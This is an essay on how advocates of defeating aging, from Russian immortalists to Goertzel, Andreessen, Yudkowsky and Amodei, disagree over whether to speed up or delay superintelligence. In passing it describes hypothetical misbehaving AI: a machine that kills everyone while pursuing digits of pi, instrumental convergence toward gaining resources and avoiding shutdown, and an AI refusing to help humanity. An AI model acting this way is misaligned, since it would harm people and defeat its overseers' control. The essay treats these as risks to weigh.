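Age explains only part of the disagreement over when to build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Alex Zhavoronkov are both 47, and both want people to stop dying of old age. But Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while Zhavoronkov thinks a hostile AI is too unlikely to deserve much attention. They differ over the chance that AI will kill everyone. Other people who want to defeat death differ over whether waiting would make AI safer, or whether medicine can cure aging without AI.

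### Batin and the Russian movement

Batin has said little in public about AI since the book. In a 2021 interview, he guessed that a megaproject against aging would take about ten years to organise and another ten to produce its first results in people. That would put the results in 2040–2045, and he said that forecasts for strong AI, roughly what others call AGI, gave the same dates. He proposed open data, patient-initiated trials and pressure on governments, and did not say that AI would provide the cure. The only catastrophe he mentioned that might kill people before age-related disease did was nuclear war.

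*Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging* does not mention AI. In it, Batin says that the field lacks money, that only political pressure will produce it, and that refusing to pay for the research is a crime. He has no known statement on whether AI companies should slow down. Perhaps he thinks funding matters more than AI. If enough money could produce a cure by 2045, AGI would be useful but not essential, and its date would matter less to him. He may also still hold the book's view that delay is useless, without having repeated it.

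Bernstein's ethnography covers people who want to defeat death but disagree about how, including cryonics entrepreneurs, biologists, brain technology enthusiasts and Orthodox followers of Fedorov. One dispute was over whether biology alone would be enough, as Batin had once told her it would be. Another was over whether competing companies could ever produce immortality. Turchin denied this more insistently than Batin did.

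The argument about companies matters more now than it did when Bernstein published her book in 2019, because private companies build the most capable AI. Anyone who agrees with Turchin has little reason to expect that a race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will end death. But Bernstein did her fieldwork before chatbots became popular, so it is poor evidence of how the movement divides over AI today. Russian immortalists were already discussing AI's dangers by then. In March 2018, Igor Artyukhov of KrioRus gave a talk on the "expectations, limits and dangers" of AI, and put medicine first in his list of possible uses.

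### Medvedev's superintelligent people

Danila Medvedev, who helped found the Russian movement, doubts that technology will save anyone by itself. In a 2021 interview with Realnoe Vremya, *Futurologist Medvedev about cryonics, immortality and pandemic*, he said that scientists who study aging were less optimistic than they had been twenty years earlier. He preferred cryonics, artificial organs and head transplants.

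Medvedev gave the artificial heart as an example of what goes wrong. American developers built one around 2000 but were allowed to test it on only ten calves, so they missed faults that appeared when they put it into twelve people. He says engineers can make such a heart but cannot get it certified. If he is right, a cleverer designer would help only by finding the faults without testing on calves. An AI might find some of them by simulation, but regulators would still want to see the heart work in animals and people.

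Medvedev nevertheless wants radical technology quickly. "If we develop slowly, everything will die, collapse," he told Realnoe Vremya, because humanity could run out of natural resources. Batin and Turchin have a similar view of delay. Among sudden dangers to humanity, Medvedev mentioned asteroids, solar explosions and pandemics, but not AI.

Medvedev's own project is to make people more intelligent. In 2012 he co-founded NeyroKod, a software platform for working on complex problems. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, it follows the ideas of Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse and wanted computers to strengthen human thinking. The platform is supposed to represent ideas as connected structures instead of lines of text, and to teach the machine to help its user. In *Humans First*, a March talk to a sociology conference, Medvedev (2025) proposed creating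 a superintelligent elite as the basis of a new society, and contrasted human-centred societies with machine-centred ones.

An intelligent person already has human goals, so this plan avoids the problem of giving goals to a machine. But people would have to improve very fast to keep up with AI. When Medvedev founded NeyroKod, neural networks had just become good at naming objects in photographs. They now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and no tool has raised human intelligence nearly as much. Enhanced people could keep up only if somebody slowed AI development. Medvedev would then have to exempt AI from his warning against slow development, and he has not said that he does.

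Medvedev's biography says he wants immortality for everyone, but a small "elite" of superintelligent people could abuse its power, much as the owners of an obedient AI could.

### Zhavoronkov's comparison of AI with aging

Zhavoronkov was born in Riga when Latvia was part of the Soviet Union, and later earned a doctorate in physics at Moscow State University. Unlike Medvedev, he relies on AI. In an interview quoted by Futurism, he said that doctors would never gain full control over aging without it. Hetzner (2024) reports that he still held this view that July.

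In proto.life's *Alex Zhavoronkov*, published in November 2022, he said he considers himself an effective altruist but thinks some in that movement give too much priority to unlikely threats such as evil AI. He said there is no point in worrying about conscious robots "killing you in fifty years when aging is going to kill you for sure".

Aging, unlike AI, is certain to kill people who receive no cure, but a sensible priority also depends on how many people each danger would kill and how far anyone can reduce it. Zhavoronkov measures success in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one and a year of illness as less. He calculated that a drug giving everyone on Earth one extra year would add eight billion of these years. If people have 40 reasonably healthy years left on average, an AI that killed everyone would destroy about 330 billion. Lowering the chance of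 that by 2.5 percentage points would be worth as much as his drug.

His ranking is therefore correct if the risk from AI is well below 2.5 per cent, or if nobody can do much about it. He could also reply that he knows how to develop drugs but not how to make AI safe. He reasons this way about nuclear war, which he ranks above aging but doesn't think he can feasibly prevent. This reply would justify his choice of career, but it would not show that other people worry too much about AI. His remark also makes the danger sound more exotic than it is, since the machine told to calculate pi could kill everyone without being conscious.

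Zhavoronkov is confident in AI, but he has less need for AGI to arrive quickly than that confidence suggests, because Insilico's specialised systems could keep designing drugs if governments delayed it.

### Deaths as an argument for speed

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued for haste more bluntly. In his October 2023 "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called it "a form of murder" when people die because others prevented the AI that would have saved them. Batin's remark about the crime of not funding research was similar, but he was talking about money for biology.

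Andreessen listed preventable deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, but not from aging. He therefore reached an accelerationist conclusion without the immortalists' main premise. Including deaths from aging would make his figures far larger.

He could ignore the deaths that AI might cause because he did not believe they would happen. In an essay from June 2023, he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", since AI is mathematics and code, not a living thing with motives. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to hate people, but it does not answer the example of pi, in which the machine only has to choose actions that produce more digits and be powerful enough to carry them out.

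If failing to save people is murder, then killing them by launching an AI too early must be at least as bad. During a year's delay, at most about 41 million people would die of aging, or 0.5 per cent of the people now alive. So on a simple count of lives, a year's delay is better if it would cut the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Andreessen can reject that conclusion only by holding, as he does, that the risk is close to zero, or by showing that a year's delay would not reduce it.

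Ben Goertzel wants to end death, and he hopes AGI will do it. He is an American AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "AGI" and co-founded Rejuve.AI, a company whose app collects health data for longevity research. In the Lifespan Research Institute's 2025 interview *Rejuve.AI*, he said human-level AGI could be two to four years away, and that one of its first tasks should be to help "cure aging and death". If it arrived in 2029, he thought people would probably be "approximately immortal", barring freak accidents, by around 2035. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects AI to let medicine turn back aging by 2032, according to SecurityLab, a Russian technology news site.

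Goertzel's schedule allows about five years after AGI for finding treatments and opening clinics. He accepted that even a "magic pill" would first need safety tests in small groups. He also said that an AGI would not be magic, comparing it to people, who are much cleverer than tigers but would lose a fight with one. If design took one year and trials took nine, as in the earlier example, an AGI built in 2029 would not bring patients a cure until 2039. For a cure to reach them by 2035, regulators would have to accept much less evidence, or researchers would need reliable measures that quickly show whether a treatment slows aging.

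*A mini-rant about AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the idea that superintelligence would defeat death within a few years. It argues that AI learned to produce language, art and music from billions of real examples, not just from academic papers about them. Biologists have no comparable collection of detailed observations of human bodies from youth to death.

Goertzel agrees that data is scarce, and told his interviewer that even if the world opened all its medical records, they would be incredibly few compared with the complexity of the body. He hopes to collect more through the app, which pays users in a cryptocurrency, and to develop methods that learn from less data. He also wants groups of volunteers to run trials on themselves, and an AGI to build robots for tedious work such as dissecting fruit flies. Robots could speed up the work on flies, but people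 would still have to age for years before anyone knew whether a treatment had kept them alive.

Goertzel, who was 58 at the time of the interview and would be 73 in 2040, also had a plan in case AGI took that long. In the meantime, he said, simpler systems might make "huge progress toward solving aging" by using the same data. He called this hedging his bets. Such progress would also weaken the case for hurrying to AGI, because the better the simpler systems are, the fewer people would die during a delay.

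In forecasting immortality by 2035, Goertzel made an exception only for freak accidents, so he does not seem to have allowed for extinction. He has considered the danger elsewhere. In a 2010 essay, he rejected what he called the "Scary Idea", that an advanced AGI without proven safety would almost certainly destroy humanity. He accepted that AGI could be dangerous but thought nobody had given a good argument that disaster was so likely. Two years later, he saw some value in delaying superintelligence until people understood it better, and discussed building an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would watch the world and enforce the delay. But in 2023 he opposed a proposed six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

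### Accepting the danger as a price

Andreessen wants AI developed quickly because he denies that it is dangerous. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom accepts that the danger may be large but concludes that people alive today should sometimes risk it, because otherwise they would die of aging.

*…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, a LessWrong post that discusses the paper, suggests that the choice between speed and caution depends heavily on how much a person cares about people who do not yet exist.

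Concern for future people matters, but even a purely selfish 40-year-old can have good reason to wait more than a decade if AI is becoming safer quickly enough.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the people building AI would lose a few decades of life if it killed them but might gain centuries if it cured aging. Arguments about distant generations are therefore unlikely to restrain them, according to the essay, which suggests placating them by curing aging in another way.

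There is little evidence that the fear of death drives the AI race. A LessWrong writer who proposed the idea admitted that it was speculation, because few people say openly that they want to live forever. Sam Altman is clearly interested in longevity, since he has invested $180 million in the longevity company Retro Biosciences. But companies would have strong commercial reasons to race even if their founders expected to live a normal lifespan.

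### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky himself once wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, to stop people from dying. In "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he wrote as a teenager in 1996, he complained of "a planetary death rate of 150,000 sentient beings per day". He assumed at the time that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it.

Yudkowsky still hopes to see death defeated. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, written with Nate Soares to accompany their 2025 book on AI and extinction, he recalls spending several years as an accelerationist before recognising that "AI alignment didn't come free". He and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds more intelligent than its own, but they object to the idea that people must do it now or never.

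They accept that people would die if a safe superintelligence were delayed, but they reply that a superintelligence built now would kill "exactly the same people", along with everyone else. In the meantime, they want faster biomedical research, narrow AI to help with it, and brain preservation for people who die too soon. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

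Some people privately admit that they would risk everyone's life for a small chance of personal immortality, according to Yudkowsky and Soares. The two writers call this "mustache-twirling villainy" and advise such people to sign up for brain preservation, which offers better odds than "a rogue superintelligence". The comparison is true but proves very little, because these people are considering a superintelligence that might turn out to be safe, whereas one known to be rogue offers no chance at all.

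Suppose a man will certainly die during the delay, and preservation gives him a 12.5 per cent chance of revival, as present estimates suggest. Even if safe AI were certain to arrive later, preservation would be his better choice only if launching now carried a risk of catastrophe above 87.5 per cent. If the risk were 20 per cent, launching would give him an 80 per cent chance of survival. Yudkowsky's advice is consistent with his view that catastrophe is almost certain with anything like today's methods. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower would have to reject the advice or find an unselfish reason to follow it.

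### Istvan's worry that AI will come first

Zoltan Istvan, who at 53 is the same age as Turchin, ran for US president in 2016 as a transhumanist. When he became interested in the movement, he thought extreme life extension was about 20 years away. ForkLog's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that ChatGPT changed his mind. He told the news site Decrypt that AI had advanced much faster than the life sciences over the previous two years, and that AGI would arrive long before medicine could make anyone immortal. He concluded that AI was perhaps "our main threat to achieving immortality".

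Goertzel expects the same order of events and welcomes it. He thinks AGI will help cure aging, while Istvan fears it will refuse to. Istvan imagined that an AI might ask why it should make organs for people who are destroying the planet, or might lose interest in them.

This version of the danger is less convincing than the machine calculating pi, because an AI that judges humanity would already have something like moral opinions. He argues more convincingly that if biology had kept pace, people might have cured aging before they had to decide about AGI, and could then have taken as long as they liked over safety. ForkLog also reports that he remained optimistic about extending life, replacing limbs and connecting brains to computers. He didn't say whether anyone should slow AI down.

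### Mice as a form of AI safety

The British futurist David Wood, who wants medicine to catch up with aging, works part-time as an executive director of the LEV Foundation, a longevity charity that de Grey set up. In *Against Contractionism*, published in Mindplex, he argues that coming technologies could bring either global destruction or superabundance, much as Batin and Turchin did in their book.

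Wood (February 2026) argues in *Removing the pressure to rush* that funders can reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by paying for experiments on middle-aged mice. The foundation's second Robust Mouse Rejuvenation study is designed to extend the mice's healthy lives substantially, and Wood thinks it has a good chance of doing so. He reasons that if people saw this happen without superintelligence, they would feel less pressure to rush towards it.

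Even a selfish immortalist should accept much less AI risk if ordinary medicine offers a good chance of a cure. But a successful mouse experiment would not by itself raise anyone's chance much, because most treatments that lengthen the lives of mice do much less for people, or nothing. It would also do little to calm companies racing for profit. Wood's foundation would receive some of the money he recommends spending, though that is no reason to think the experiment will fail.

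### Amodei's hope and caution

Dario Amodei expects as much from AI as many accelerationists do. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150, and that people who lived that long might reach longevity escape velocity, though biology might not allow it. Because experiments and trials would still take time, he expected a decade of very fast progress rather than an instant cure.

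Amodei has a personal reason to care about speed. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that he gets angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow everything down, because his father died of an illness that became far more curable a few years later.

Chinen (2026), in *How many countries of geniuses will it take to end death?*, credits Amodei with unusually good forecasts of how AI would improve at programming. In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei expected "a country of geniuses" in about two years, with a range of one to four. Chinen jokes that a town of geniuses was not enough, since people have tried that before and "got a bomb instead". The serious point is that some of the best scientists in the world, gathered at Los Alamos, worked on the goal their government had set.

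That second essay, from January 2026, dealt mainly with the dangers, but Häggström still classed it as accelerationist because Amodei insisted that pushing AI forward was the only option. The essay ends with the words "We have no time to lose."

Häggström also criticizes Amodei's treatment of instrumental convergence, the theory that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Amodei argues that people who do not build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories turn out to be wrong. Häggström thinks Amodei owes it to the public to say specifically what he has seen that makes the dire predictions likely to fail. Häggström is right that the unreliability of theory is not reassuring by itself, because if nobody can predict from theory how an AI will behave, developers cannot predict that it will be safe either.

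Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, eight months after that essay, and his company delayed its next model in November. He still opposes a general pause. He reached this position without giving up any of his medical hopes. In 2025 he put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Those numbers are enough to justify his request, even on purely selfish grounds. Suppose the whole 25 per cent is a risk of death, and the risk from other catastrophes stays at 0.2 per cent a year. A man of Amodei's age, in his early forties, would then gain from a two-year wait if it cut AI risk by about 0.6 percentage points. To refuse the wait, he would have to believe that two years of safety research would achieve almost nothing. An 80-year-old would need a cut of about 11 points, which is still less than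 half the risk.

### How close Batin and Turchin came to acceleration

In 2013 Batin and Turchin held that delay merely prolongs the danger and that humanity should hurry. Judged by pages 257 and 258 of their book alone, they were accelerationists. But they wanted to move fast because they took the danger seriously, whereas Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. They cited even odds of catastrophe within a century and devoted much of the book to that risk.

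Medvedev's warning of collapse comes closest to those pages. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about haste, but mainly because of the years people would gain, whereas Batin and Turchin were thinking of the safety of civilisation. They also demanded world control and limits on dangerous research, which accelerationists rarely do. If AGI counts as a dangerous technology, those demands put them closer to Amodei, or even to Yudkowsky.

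Turchin had translated Yudkowsky's paper on AI risk into Russian, so he knew the case for caution, and he has since become more cautious himself. In 2018 he and his co-authors accepted that alignment might take decades, which is a reason to want more time. In 2019 he called the pursuit of superhuman AI dangerous and preferred to use money to speed up life extension. But he also kept rapid technological development among his plans against extinction, and in the exchange of about 2025 he did not say whether he would give up AGI if nobody could make it benevolent. He shares most of Yudkowsky's fears and Goertzel's hopes but has no clear view on delay. Batin's later interviews are about money and politics and don't show whether he still agrees with the book.

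| Person and date | Danger from AI | Does delay help? | Can people cure aging without AGI? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batin and Turchin, 2013 | Serious, within even odds of catastrophe from all causes | No, it prolongs the vulnerable period | They look mainly to friendly AI | Advance quickly, but control dangerous technologies |
| Turchin, 2017–2025 | Could kill everyone | Unclear | Narrow AI might keep some people alive long enough | Build benevolent AI and prepare backups |
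| Batin, 2021–2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Perhaps, with far more money | Build political support for research |
| Medvedev, 2021–2025 | Not stated | Slow development in general ends in collapse | Aging research disappoints him | Enhance human intelligence, and use cryonics and new bodies |
| Zhavoronkov, 2022–2025 | Low | Not stated | Specialised AI may do much of the work | Put aging first |
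| Andreessen, 2023 | A "category error" | No, it costs lives | Not discussed | Do not slow AI |
| Goertzel, 2010–2025 | Real, but extinction is far from certain | Rejected the 2023 pause | Perhaps, if AGI comes late | Build AGI and collect data for it |
| Bostrom, 2026 | Possibly high | Often, for a limited time | Assumes not | Reach AGI quickly, then pause |
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | Almost certain extinction with present methods | Yes | Yes, for many diseases of aging | Stop, and use biomedicine and brain preservation |
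| Istvan, 2024 | Perhaps the main threat to immortality | Not stated | Not before AGI arrives | Worry about AI, but keep hoping |
| Wood, 2026 | Possibly catastrophic | Yes, people should not rush | Mouse trials could make it look possible | Fund rejuvenation to reduce the pressure |
| Amodei, 2024–2026 | 25% chance of going very badly | Yes, a year or two could help greatly | Expects powerful AI to do it | Build AI, but more slowly |
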